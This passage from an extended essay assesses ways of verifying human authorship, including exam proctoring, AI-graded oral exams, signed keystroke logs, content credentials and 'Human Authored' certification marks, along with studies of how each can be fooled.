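Bergmans and colleagues compare online proctoring to a placebo, because most of the students expected it to deter cheating even though it caught so little. Deterrence could still be useful. Dendir and Maxwell, whom Bergmans and colleagues cite, found that average scores in two online courses fell by 10 to 20% after the courses introduced webcam proctoring. Less cheating would explain the fall, though anxiety may also have contributed. In *Examining the Examiners* (2021), 63% of surveyed students said proctoring made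 them less likely to cheat, but 21% mentioned that students could get round it with a second device. In *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023), eleven of the 26 teachers who used proctoring tools thought the tools reduced cheating and eleven disagreed.

More recent research has concentrated on suspicious behaviour, which is easier to count than cheating. In *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, Akçapınar (2026) classified 23 of 52 students as high-risk because they copied, right-clicked or left the exam window during a computer exam. An invigilator was in the room, so it is more likely that many of these actions were innocent than that supervision failed badly. Akçapınar's program predicted the label from students' earlier online activity with 73% accuracy, but calling everyone low-risk would have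 been right 56% of the time. Repeating the Twente experiment with 2026's AI tools would be much more useful.

### Exam bodies that went back to centres

Some exam bodies are not waiting for such a test. On 4 November 2025 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global body based in Britain, stopped selling remote on-demand exams in countries where it has exam centres. From March 2026 it moved its scheduled exams there into centres too. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* attributes the change to concern about security "as technology evolves", and City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* reports that the association found online tests too hard to police now that students have AI tools. Remote exams remain available in countries without a centre, and one diploma in sustainability stays remote everywhere.

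The LSAT, the American law-school admission test, then moved to in-person testing in August 2026. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* reports that 39% of the 26,559 people who took the August 2025 test did so remotely. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the test, had already suspended online testing in mainland China after the October 2025 sitting. Krinsky, in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, blames increasingly aggressive companies that sell cheating services. The council offers no in-person test there, so honest candidates lost their only local option.

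Susan Krinsky, the council's chief of staff, says in a later announcement, *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, that remote candidates were about 40% of the total but accounted for most "score holds", results that the council delays for reasons of test integrity. A remote candidate was therefore at least one and a half times as likely as an in-person one to have a score held. A hold indicates only suspicion, so this doesn't measure cheating. Neither ACCA's statement nor Krinsky's gives cheating rates for the two settings, and Krinsky adds that testing in centres is "not a panacea".

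The LSAT's writing exercise is still remote, which is odd because prose is one of the easiest things to get from a language model. LSAC's *LSAT Inbox* tells candidates to complete the exercise through the online service ProctorU.

### Asking about the work

An examiner who doubts a finished essay can also question its author. Socrates complains in Plato's *Phaedrus* that a reader who questions a written text only gets the same words back. Schnell uses this complaint to explain the difference between a detector and Turing's interrogator, who could ask another question whenever an answer was unclear.

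The formula for the smallest possible error covers conversations as well. Let π be a questioning strategy, which is a rule for choosing each question in the light of the answers so far. TV(π) is the total variation distance between the conversations that the two possible sources would produce under that strategy. A detector has to accept whatever separation the essay provides, but the examiner can look for the strategy that gives the largest. If the sources are equally likely at the start, the smallest possible error is then:

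*R* = ½(1 − max TV(π))

For example, an examiner might want to separate students who worked out the library argument themselves from students who read a model's essay once and submitted it. If the examiner asked for the main argument, perhaps 95% of the first group and 85% of the second would answer well. Because answers are graded only as good or bad, TV is the difference between those figures, 0.1, and the examiner would be wrong 45% of the time. The examiner could instead ask which paragraphs would still hold if the town offered a mobile library twice a week. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second answered well, TV would be 0.5 and the examiner would be wrong 25% of the time.

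Follow-up questions can reduce the error further. If Ana says that elderly residents could not climb into the van, the examiner can ask why her essay never mentions them. The best adaptive strategy is never worse than the best fixed list of questions, because the examiner can always ignore the answers and use the list.

Oral questioning is much better at testing whether Ana understands the argument than whether she wrote the prose, so how much it reveals depends on which of her three histories is true. If she worked out the argument and a model wrote the sentences, she should do very well, though almost none of the wording is hers. She may struggle to explain the order of the points if she wrote every sentence from a model's outline.

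In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) make the stronger claim that students cannot improvise consistent answers about decisions in work they did not do themselves. They had good reason to be suspicious, since many of their students at New York University could not explain a single decision in the projects they had submitted. But a student who spends an evening studying an AI-generated project may be able to explain it, and one who did the work a month ago may have forgotten the details. A student taking an oral exam at home could also have a model suggest answers.

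### Oral exams for hundreds of students

The usual objection to oral exams is that they take too much staff time. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites for comparison a course with 628 students, in which 21 staff gave each student two five-minute exams. This took about 180 hours of staff time in total, or roughly 17 minutes per student for ten minutes of questioning.

AI examiners are much cheaper. Ipeirotis and Rizakos used a voice system to examine 36 students in one term and 37 in the next, and had three language models grade the transcripts. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate a full cost of about $3.40 for a 30-minute exam. For 1,000 students that would be $3,400, compared with about $25,000 for two human graders. In the first term, the three models initially gave identical marks on only 29% of the individual criteria. After reading each other's reasons, they agreed on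 74%. This makes the marks more consistent but not necessarily more correct, because a model can change a correct mark to a wrong one after reading the others' reasons.

Sarne and colleagues ran a larger trial at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where an AI system examined 247 operating-systems students on code they had submitted. The students were allowed to use AI to write the code. Each had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about specific lines. The models cost at most $1.37 per exam on average. On the final exercise, the exam score had no clear relationship with the quality of the code (a correlation of −0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match), but it correlated moderately with the student's average grade across the degree (0.42).

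This is good evidence that the finished code no longer showed much about who understood it, but weaker evidence that the exam measured understanding of the code in particular, since strong students may be better at explaining things. Sarne and colleagues also did not compare the AI's marks with a human examiner's. The system separately recorded an unvalidated judgment of whether each student had written the code, and in 19 of 461 exams it marked authorship as not established. Staff reviewed those cases and changed no grades. Keeping the authorship judgment separate from the marks is sensible, because it keeps the system from treating a nervous student as someone who didn't write the code.

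Students filed 23 appeals, and all five that challenged the oral exam succeeded. But appeals can greatly undercount mistakes. In one exercise, the AI that reviewed the code deducted points from 148 students for a fault in a file the staff had supplied, which led to only 13 appeals. The university corrected everyone's marks.

Fairness between students is harder to assess. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that students across demographic groups described positive experiences of large oral exams, and that stress fell after the first exam. These findings do not establish whether the marks were equally accurate across groups. The review also finds that consistency depends on scripting, but an examiner who sticks to a script cannot pursue a strange answer, which is the main advantage of live questions. An examiner who improvises may give some students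 harder questions. A reasonable compromise is to set the topics and marking rules in advance and leave the follow-up questions unscripted.

### Costs to honest candidates

Remote supervision requires honest people to let strangers record their homes. The Twente students worried about who would see the recordings, how long the university would keep them, and what the browser extension could do. In *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, Woldeab and Brothen (2021) surveyed 237 American undergraduates who had used Proctorio and found that many feared it would wrongly flag them. Such fear can cause the restlessness that proctoring software flags. In the Twente recordings, the software flagged students for looking away while they worked out an answer on paper.

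The base-rate problem with text detectors applies to human reviewers too. If 25 of the 500 students in an exam cheated, and reviewers performed as they did at Twente, catching one cheat in six and suspecting one honest student in 24, the reviewers would catch about four cheats and suspect about 20 honest students. The Twente rates come from tiny groups and could be quite inaccurate, but a university would need far better detection and false-suspicion rates before treating a suspicion as proof.

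Returning to exam centres means candidates are no longer filmed at home, but it creates other problems. The LSAC normally grants a distance exception only to candidates with no centre within 180 miles, and it does not pay for travel or hotels. It lets some disabled candidates take the test remotely under live human supervision. ACCA instead says it will meet additional support needs inside its centres, which may not help candidates whose disability makes the journey the hardest part.

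A supervised room does not need staff in it. Bar-Ilan left its exam room unattended and unlocked, with a restricted computer and two cameras. The instructor watched an average of five minutes from each hour of recording and found no violations. Because any given minute had about a one-in-twelve chance of being reviewed, the instructor would probably have missed a quick look at a phone.

### Work that nobody can watch

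Exams are easy to supervise because they are short and everyone takes them at a scheduled time. Ipeirotis and Rizakos point out that a project-based course loses much of its value if students have to do all the work in a room, under a time limit and without materials. Professional writing is even less like an exam. Kundizeza's prizewinning story took 27 recorded hours, and Orélien says he worked on the first draft of his novel for about two years. An invigilator who sat beside a novelist for 1,000 hours at $25 an hour would cost $25,000, more than many books earn, and would miss any ideas the novelist had away from the desk.

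Publishers could ask an accused author to write a chapter under supervision. A good chapter would show that the author can write, but not that they wrote the submitted manuscript, much as van Meegeren's demonstration did not settle who painted the *Last Supper*. A bad chapter might only show that the author writes slowly and works poorly when watched. A long interview about abandoned subplots and the reasons for particular cuts would probably be fairer. It would work best against someone who had bought a finished manuscript, because someone who had spent six months directing a model through every chapter could answer most of the questions.

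## Recording the work as it is done

Unlike an invigilator, a program can record 1,000 hours of a novelist's typing for almost nothing. Many writers already have partial records, such as the drafts and timestamps that helped Kundizeza keep the Caine Prize. But people can alter ordinary files, so investigators must decide how much to trust whoever kept them. Several newer tools are designed to record the work in a form that a stranger can check.

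### From keystrokes to a certificate

Suppose Ana writes her library essay in one of these tools. Products differ, but a fairly complete one would work like this:

1. It captures events as they happen, including key presses, deletions and pastes, and perhaps each time she leaves the window.
2. It notes the time of each event.
3. At regular intervals, say every 30 seconds, it computes a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) from the current text, the latest events and the previous fingerprint.
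4. It adds the fingerprint of the finished file, so that nobody can attach the record to a different essay.
5. It signs the result with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.
6. Her teacher, or anyone else, recomputes the fingerprints and checks the signature with the matching public key.

The third step produces a hash chain. Let *d*ₙ be the text at checkpoint *n*, *e*ₙ the events since the previous checkpoint, and H the hash function. The new fingerprint is then

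*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *d*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

If Ana later rewrites the events at checkpoint 3, *h*₃ changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. But the hash function is public, so she could recompute them all. The chain protects the record only once someone else holds or has signed its last fingerprint. If the private key is on Ana's own laptop, the signature shows only that she vouches for the record.

*HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a writing platform that covers most of these steps. A teacher decides in advance whether students may paste text, and whether they may use the built-in AI assistant for everything, only for chat, only for polishing, or not at all. The platform logs 27 kinds of activity. When a student submits, the server closes the session, calculates how much of the text the student typed, pasted or took from the assistant, and issues a signed certificate with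 a replay of the writing. The certificate includes the rules that applied, so a reader can see which definition of "AI-written" the school was using.

Zhu and colleagues describe no hash chain, and the signature covers only selected parts of the certificate. A reader has to trust whoever runs the server for the rest. Anyone may install the software on their own server, so a teacher also needs to know whose key signed the certificate.

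In June 2026 the same researchers informally tested, once, the AI assistant that the detection company GPTZero includes in its extension for Google Docs. GPTZero's own scan rated the assistant's text as human, but a log of the session would have shown where the text came from.

AI agents can now operate a writing program themselves, so Humanly also includes a detector for automated typing. It flagged 17 of 20 sessions completed by an agent running on GPT-5.5 and none of 17 completed by people. Seventeen human sessions are too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

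### Proving that time passed

In *Proof of Process*, David Condrey (2026) proposes a format for records that the writer's own computer makes, without a company's server. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Its first page names an IETF working group and gives "Standards Track" as the intended status, which could easily mislead a buyer into thinking it is an adopted standard. It is an individual's draft that no working group had adopted, and the February version expired on 15 August 2026.

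The format uses a hash chain, but a writer who controls the computer could fabricate a whole chain in seconds. Condrey's answer is to put a verifiable delay function into each checkpoint. This is a calculation that takes a long time to do and very little time to check. In one common type, the computer squares a number, divides by a fixed number *N*, keeps the remainder, and repeats. Starting from 3 with *N* = 77, it gets 9, then 4 (the remainder of 81), then 16, then 25. After *T* squarings of a starting number *x*, the result is

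*y* = *x*^(2^*T*) mod *N*

Real systems use an *N* hundreds of digits long and a very large *T*. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. Nobody knows a general shortcut that works without the factors of *N*. The computer also produces a short proof that lets a checker confirm *y* without repeating the work.

A record with 120 checkpoints and 30 seconds of squaring in each takes at least about an hour to make, unless the computer is faster than the designers allowed for. But nobody has to be writing during that time. A forger could produce a 27-hour record like Kundizeza's by leaving a computer running over a weekend. The delay also doesn't show when the record was made, since someone could compute a chain this afternoon and date it last March. The draft allows an optional timestamp from an outside service, which would be much better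 evidence of when the record existed.

Condrey is careful about most of these limits. The draft separates what the cryptography guarantees, such as the order of the checkpoints and the minimum time, from what a checker may infer, such as whether one person did all the typing. It explicitly excludes classifying a text as human or AI-written. Condrey is less careful in the abstract, which describes the system as able to "cryptographically distinguish" human keystrokes from algorithmic generation. The cryptography only protects measurements of typing, and somebody still has to interpret them.

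### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record since the key holder signed it. Ana's teacher also needs the record to be complete and to mean what it appears to mean, but the signature doesn't establish either of these.

Humanly's log can show that Ana left the window at 8.10 and came back at 8.25, but not which website, program or device she used in between. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a writer can type out or dictate text from an outside AI, and that writing done elsewhere leaves no record. More signatures would not help, because a system can perfectly preserve false material once someone has entered it, as the libraries did with Drewe's catalogues.

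Signed photographs are an example of records that can be unaltered and still mislead. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for signed records called Content Credentials. A camera that supports it takes a fingerprint of each new picture, adds details such as the time and the camera model, and signs them with a key. Compatible editing software can add a signed record of later changes. A viewer checks that the fingerprint matches the picture and that the signer's certificate comes from a recognised issuer.

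OpenAI attaches Content Credentials to pictures that its models generate, so a credential does not show that a person made the picture. Credentials are also easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot, so a missing credential is weak evidence of how a picture was made.

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in 2025. That September, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. The cryptography was unbroken, the camera's signature was valid, and nobody had changed the file afterwards, but viewers would have been wrong to conclude that the camera had photographed the scene. Because a signature made through the flaw looked like any other, revoking the certificates also left other owners' genuine photographs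 without a valid certificate.

### Human typing and copied text

Someone reading a keystroke log can make a similar mistake by assuming that the person who typed a text also composed it. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (Condrey, January 2026) examines systems that judge a writer by typing rhythm. Its main data are 13,000 sessions in which 1,060 people composed text at a keyboard.

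The central measure is how much the gaps between keystrokes vary, calculated as their standard deviation divided by their mean. If every gap were the same length, it would be 0. People type in bursts and stop to think, and the human sessions averaged 0.99. Condrey also simulated 5,000 sessions of automated typing, whose values averaged 0.15 and never overlapped with the human ones. Five classifiers, using this measure and six others, separated the two groups perfectly. But when Condrey gave them 2,000 records with forged timings that imitated human typing, they classified at least 99.8% as human.

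The perfect score meant little, because the simulated automation typed very fast and very evenly. The 99.8% is also less damning than it seems, since the classifiers had never seen a forgery of this kind and would probably catch more if trained on some. Condrey's test of stricter cut-offs is more worrying. Requiring a variation of at least 0.8 still let through 59% of the best forgeries and rejected 16% of the real people. Although that test used only one of the seven measures, a school could hardly accept those error rates.

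A cheat who is willing to copy-type, which means typing out by hand a text that a machine or another person composed, does not need to forge timings. Condrey took 34 sessions from another team's data in which people had typed out essays by ChatGPT, and all 34 passed. Condrey tested them only against a cut-off of 0.27 on the variation measure, chosen to separate people from automated typing, and did not run them through the five classifiers. So the result shows that people who copy still type like people, as most readers would expect.

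A fairer comparison uses the same team's 37 sessions in which people composed their own answers. A simple classifier that used only the variation measure misclassified 39% of the 71 sessions, compared with 48% for always guessing "composed". The measure helps a little, but not nearly enough to certify anyone.

Condrey also offers a proof that timing carries no information about whether somebody copied a text. The proof assumes that a person types the same words with the same rhythm whether composing or copying, which is almost the same as assuming the conclusion. Condrey concedes that the assumption is false and argues instead from the size of the difference. The best classifier using the variation measure would be wrong about 26% of the time where people copied fixed phrases, and about 47% of the time for the ChatGPT essays.

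Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company developing the kind of process attestation that the paper recommends instead. That is a reason to want independent tests, though Condrey has released the code, and the basic point about copying doesn't depend on trusting anyone.

Typing rhythm is no better at showing how much help a writer had. Condrey studied 1,446 sessions in which people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3, a much older model. The typing rhythm of those who accepted at least half of the suggestions varied slightly more than that of those who accepted fewer, so it looked, if anything, less like a machine's.

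How useful a log is therefore depends on how people cheat. Suppose machines wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, and 150 of the cheats pasted the text while 50 copy-typed it. Without logs, a school can be 80% confident that a person wrote a given essay. A log that detects only pasting rules out 150 essays. People wrote 800 of the remaining 850, so confidence in an essay with a clean log rises to 94%. If *c* essays were copy-typed, that confidence is 800 ÷ (800 + *c*).

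| Pasted | Copy-typed | Essays with a clean log | Share of those that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 850 | 94% |
| 100 | 100 | 900 | 89% |
| 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% |

In the last row the log is useless, and a class could reach that point within a term, once students learn what it detects. Retyping Ana's 1,500 words at 50 words a minute would take half an hour, and the tedium may deter a few cheats whom the log cannot detect. The example also makes the log look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that honest students never paste, when many of them move paragraphs between files.

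### Telling composing from copying

Besides typing rhythm, logs record how a text was revised. Somebody composing an essay tends to start a sentence, delete half of it, and go back to insert a word in an earlier paragraph, whereas somebody copying tends to type from the first word to the last and correct only typos. If software can detect that difference reliably, the results in the last row of the table improve considerably. Software that caught 80% of copy-typists and wrongly flagged 5% of honest students would leave 760 human essays and 40 copied ones with clean logs. An essay with a clean log would again be 95% likely to be human, but 40 honest students would have been flagged.

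The testing organisation ETS was studying these differences before ChatGPT existed. *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing* (Deane, Roth and colleagues, 2018) compared keystroke logs from the three activities. Hao, who also works at ETS, reports that later studies led by Deane and by Jiang effectively separated authentic writing from copied or AI-generated answers. Hao co-wrote both studies, so this summary also comes from an interested party, but the studies concern real writing assessments. Jiang's group also found negligible differences in fairness between most demographic groups, and some small differences by gender.

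*Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the data that Condrey reused. Students answered questions unaided in one session and typed out ChatGPT's answers in a second. Another 90 people did the same but paraphrased ChatGPT's answers as they typed. The researchers added two older keystroke datasets and tested their detectors on writers and texts that were not in the training data.

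The detectors' F1 scores ranged from 64% to 96%, depending on the conditions. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of copied sessions that the detector catches. Flagging every session gives an F1 of 67% in a test where half of them are copied, so performance ranged from useless to very good. Because everyone wrote unaided first, practice may also explain some of the difference between sessions.

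These results are still more favorable to keystroke logs than Condrey's January paper acknowledges. Condrey writes that earlier studies tested only automated or pasted input and that none considered copy-typing, but Mehta and colleagues collected their data specifically to study copy-typing. They do assume that students cannot tamper with the logging software, and Condrey's forged timings violate that assumption. It could hold on a locked-down exam computer, but probably not on a student's own laptop.

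Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, asked 69 people to compose answers, copy AI answers and paraphrase AI answers, and found the paraphrased answers hardest to identify. That makes sense, because someone who rewords a model's sentences is doing some composing.

By March, Condrey was more optimistic about typing data. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) proposes checking whether a writer pauses longer before difficult words. Someone composing a sentence should slow down where the content is hard, while a copyist's speed should depend mostly on the mechanics of typing. The program scores the difficulty of each word, measures the pause before it, and calculates the rank correlation between the two. A value of 1 means that the harder the word, the longer the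 pause before it, and 0 means no such relationship.

Condrey gives typical values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and less than 0.15 for copying, but the two ranges come from separate datasets, with different people doing different tasks. The paper's own test used essays by 4,971 real writers and reached an AUC of 0.83 against four kinds of apparently simulated attack. Condrey leaves a study in which the same people both compose and copy for future work. The March paper therefore offers a plausible measure but little direct evidence on copying, and it cites Mehta and colleagues for that evidence.

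Condrey also estimates that someone would need 30 to 60 minutes to prepare a convincing performance of a 1,500-word text, and argues that they might as well write it themselves. Nobody seems to have tested this estimate. But many students would need several hours to write a good essay of that length, and some could not write one at all.

A more basic problem with treating copying as cheating is that writers may be copying their own work, as a novelist does when typing up a handwritten draft. In one of the older collections that Mehta and colleagues used, the "copied" sessions were of people retyping texts they had written themselves. A detector trained on such data may correctly identify copying without showing who composed the words. For writers who don't compose at the keyboard, a photographed notebook is probably more useful than any typing log, although the notebook could also be copied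 from something else.

### The record is another output

A log reaches the person who checks it as a finished file, just as the essay does. The limit on detectors, *R* = ½(1 − TV), therefore applies to the essay and the log together, with TV now measuring how far honest pairs of text and log differ from dishonest ones. A log cannot make the best possible checker worse, but it may not help either. Suppose that for any text *x*, a forger could generate a log *l* with the same probability, *H*(*l* | *x*), that an honest writer of that text would have produced it. An honest pair then has probability *H*(*x*)*H*(*l* | *x*) and a forged pair *A*(*x*)*H*(*l* | *x*). Since the probabilities of all the possible logs for a text add up to 1,

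½ Σ |*H*(*x*)*H*(*l* | *x*) − *A*(*x*)*H*(*l* | *x*)| = ½ Σ |*H*(*x*) − *A*(*x*)|

This is just the distance between the texts, so the checker might as well never have asked for a log.

Even imperfect forgeries can cause trouble. On the variation measure, Condrey's best forged timings had a total variation distance of 0.275 from human typing, so any checker relying on that measure alone would be wrong at least 36% of the time. Checking revisions as well should help, but only until someone writes software that forges them too.

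Using a second record, like a video of the screen, to authenticate the first leaves the same problem, because somebody could fabricate the video too. Authentication eventually has to depend on something the forger doesn't control, such as a witness in the room, an unexpected question, or a timestamp that an outside service issued before the forger had the finished text.

Illustrators often answer accusations of AI use with a time-lapse recording of the drawing, but software can generate plausible drawing steps from a finished picture. Paints-Undo, released free in July 2024 by the Stanford researcher Lvmin Zhang and colleagues, can produce a rough sketch, inked lines, colouring, shading and even changes of mind. Its makers presented it as a model of how people draw, not as a tool for forgers. Later that year, *Inverse Painting*, by Bowei Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington,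 described a similar system for paintings.

Paints-Undo produces flat images, without the stroke-by-stroke data that some drawing programs keep in their own files, so an art editor can still ask for the working file. But such software has made a time-lapse on its own much weaker evidence that a person drew a picture.

A recording can still be useful when nobody disputes that a machine was involved. On 30 January 2025 the US Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image that Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI art company Invoke, had assembled entirely from AI-generated material. Keirsey started from a generated picture and repeatedly selected areas, had the software fill them again, and chose which results to keep. The Office first refused the application for lack of human authorship, but reversed that decision after Invoke explained the process and supplied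 a time-lapse recording of it. The registration covers Keirsey's selection, coordination and arrangement of the material, but not the generated pieces.

The recording helped because the finished image doesn't show which parts Keirsey replaced or what alternatives the software had offered. But the case is a poor model for certifying that no AI was involved. Keirsey was open about using AI, and the Office generally accepts the facts in an application unless something contradicts them, so the case did not test whether an examiner could spot a fabricated recording.

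### What a log reveals about the writer

Detailed records also reveal private information about the people who make them. In *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, Condrey (2026) cites research that links typing rhythm to early Parkinson's disease, and other work that inferred emotional states from keystrokes with 77 to 88% accuracy. Typing patterns can also identify a person across documents, which Condrey argues makes them sensitive biometric data under European privacy law. A replay of the writing process shows every sentence the writer discarded.

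Some of the 30 writers in Humanly's user study were uneasy about such detailed recording. As a group, the writers gave the system an average of 3.73 out of 5 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety. A separate group of 30, who only read certificates, gave it 4.36 on questions about fairness and trust. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap is hard to interpret, but the readers' high ratings are slightly worrying because a copy-typed essay could easily earn a certificate. Zhu and colleagues want writers to know what the software logs, who can see it and how long it will be kept.

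Condrey's solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Ana's computer would first publish a commitment, a coded value that locks in her typing measurements without disclosing them. It would then prove that the committed measurements fall within the normal human range and belong to an unbroken chain of checkpoints. For an hour of writing, Condrey's program takes 23.4 seconds to generate a proof, and verifying it takes about eight thousandths of a second. Ana's school would learn that she had passed without seeing her pauses or deleted sentences.

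Hiding the measurements does not make them better evidence. Condrey writes that a successful proof certifies that some human composed the text, which goes beyond the Internet-Draft's list of permitted claims. Condrey also puts the chance of accepting a forged one-hour session below 10⁻¹¹⁸, by multiplying a 5.8% chance at one checkpoint across the equivalent of 96 independent ones. This would be reasonable if each checkpoint were a separate chance to catch the forger, but somebody who copies an essay while typing normally may pass them all for the same reason. In the abstract, Condrey acknowledges a gap between simulated and live evaluation.

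Some people also cannot produce a normal typing log. Dictation leaves no keystrokes, and screen readers and switch controls change the timing for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the text. Condrey's March paper recommends letting anyone decline the recording and offering an alternative, such as an oral defence of the work. A school that does so has to trust the oral defence enough to issue the same certificate, or students who cannot use the software will get a worse one.

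## Declarations and certification marks for human-made work

A writer who refuses a typing log can still sign a statement that no machine wrote the text. Signing takes almost no effort and works equally well for people who dictate or write by hand. A signed declaration would also have settled whether Jerry Falade's agents ever asked him about AI. But a declaration depends on the signer's honesty, so organisations that use them try to attach serious consequences to lying.

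### What authors sign

In January 2025 the Authors Guild opened its Human Authored scheme to members, and in March 2026 to anyone with a book published in the United States. The logo is a certification mark, a kind of trademark that the owner licenses to people whose goods meet a published standard. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, people must have written all but a trivial amount of the text. Authors may use ordinary spelling and grammar checkers and have AI compile the index, but a book does not qualify if AI rewrote full sentences.

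Each author proves their identity and signs a licence warranting that the book meets the definition. Non-members also pay $10 per title. The Guild does not examine the text, because it knows of no truly reliable test. It gives each book a number that readers can look up in a public database, and it relies partly on readers and other authors to report misuse. A false claim breaches the licence, infringes the trademark and may amount to consumer fraud. *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, on the scam-warning blog Writer Beware, quotes a clause covering books that don't qualify. The author must stop using the mark and, if the Guild asks, tell the distributors and customers who may have received the book.

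Canada's version began in November 2026. According to the Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program*, members make a legal declaration that the text is their own intellectual creation and that they did not produce it by prompting a generative model. Only books published since 2020 qualify, because machine-written books were practically unknown before then. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the union excludes co-authored books for now and declines to advise anyone on whether a particular work meets the definition, leaving that decision to the author.

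If Ana's essay were a book, its three histories would fare slightly differently under the American and Canadian definitions. Both would allow a light grammar correction but not the model's draft. The Canadian programme would also allow the AI outline. When the Authors Guild announced its expansion in March, it also said that outlining with AI did not disqualify a book. In its FAQ, the Guild now allows this only "at a very high level" and adds that developing characters or plot with AI goes against the spirit of the scheme, even if no machine-written words remain. A reader who sees "Human Authored" on a cover probably won't know which of these rules the author had in mind.

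Thousands of authors have signed these declarations. The American scheme covered more than 3,000 authors and 5,000 titles when it was expanded, according to Lit Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. Dillon (2026), in *Human Authored*, reports more than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books in the first six months of the Society of Authors' British scheme. The Canadian union, which has almost 3,000 members according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026), had registered close to 100 authors by the morning after its scheme launched. These figures show that many writers want the label, but they don't measure how many of the declarations are true.

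### Seals that need more than a signature

Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, describes a service that does check the text. Verify My Writing runs a manuscript through Pangram and offers a "certified human written" seal if the score is at least 95 out of 100. The Romance Studio's *How Verify My Writing Helps Publishers Spot AI-Generated Content Fast* lists a $65 price for scanning a typical novel, and Writer Beware reports a further $10 for certificates. No Film School's *Verify My Writing/ISA Create a Way to Certify Human Screenwriters* reports that the service also works with the International Screenwriters' Association.

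A score has an advantage over a pledge because it doesn't depend on the writer's honesty, but the seal has a detector's usual limits. The customer gets the result privately, and unless the service limits repeat scans, someone could try five times to get a machine-written novel past the detector for $325.

Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* describes a British mark that comes closer to process evidence. The organisation works through publishers and reviews accounts of how a book came about, the history of the manuscript, and what it calls "signature analysis". It notes that the UK's Intellectual Property Office has approved its regulations, but this approval covers the mark's rules and doesn't show that the review catches false claims.

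Small private seals have not lasted well. The Authenticity Initiative charged authors $50 a year for a seal based on a pledge, but by January 2026 Writer Beware had found no sign of its promised catalogue. Authortegrity, whose app is on hold, planned to combine detection software with identity checks and early drafts, but it counted a book as human-authored even if a person had written only half of it.

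Musicians have been arguing about the same choice. Cynthia Zhu, writing for the music-business site Hypebot, proposed that distributors, the companies that send recordings to streaming services, add a "human-first" checkbox to their upload forms. Jeffrey Anthony replies in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) that the checkbox is cheap only until a distributor accuses a customer of lying. The distributor would then need evidence, an appeals process and possibly lawyers, and the customer could move to another distributor.

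Anthony directs the Musical Form Institute, which is developing an alternative, the Certificate of Embodied Production. The institute would evaluate each recording against a published standard and could later revoke the certificate. The standard rules out generative AI, pitch correction and grid correction, in which software moves notes onto an exact beat. Many recordings of people singing and playing would therefore fail. Anthony is promoting his own institute's mark, but his objection to the checkbox holds whether or not the mark succeeds.

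| Scheme | Claim | Evidence | Checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Authored, US | People wrote all but a trifling part of the text | Signed licence and proof of identity | Nobody beforehand; the Guild follows up misuse | Loss of the mark, possible lawsuit |
| Human Authored, Canada | The sole author created the text without prompting a model | Legal declaration | The author | Liability for breaking the agreement |
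| Verify My Writing | The text scores at least 95 out of 100 | Detector score | Pangram's software | No seal |
| Books By People | A person wrote the book | Manuscript history and accounts of the writing | The organisation's reviewers | No mark |
| Certificate of Embodied Production (in development) | No generative AI, pitch correction or grid correction | Evaluation against a published standard | Musical Form Institute | Suspension or revocation |

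### Taking an author's word

John Degen, who worked on the Canadian programme, defends declarations in The Book (and Bird) Room's *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026). Degen registered his own crime novel through the British scheme. He says he has years of drafts to support the claim but no interest in a contest to prove he is human. He describes his declaration as "not about proof. It's about a promise." On this view, honest writers owe readers only their word and need not record themselves working.

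However, a reader who trusts Degen hardly needs the logo. The harder case is an author the reader has never heard of. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, addresses this case in a reply to Friedman. She argues that most authors are honest, that few would risk "liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars" for a logo nobody requires, and that much of the economy depends on enforceable promises. The Guild adds that every book contract contains warranties that publishers accept without checking, such as a promise that the work is original.

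An unchecked promise can be good evidence. Suppose people wrote 60 of 100 new books and AI wrote a substantial part of the other 40. If half of the 60 authors register and four of the other 40 lie to register, people wrote 30 of the 34 marked books, or 88%, compared with 60% of all the books. But if the other 40 were as likely to register as the 60, readers would learn nothing from the mark.

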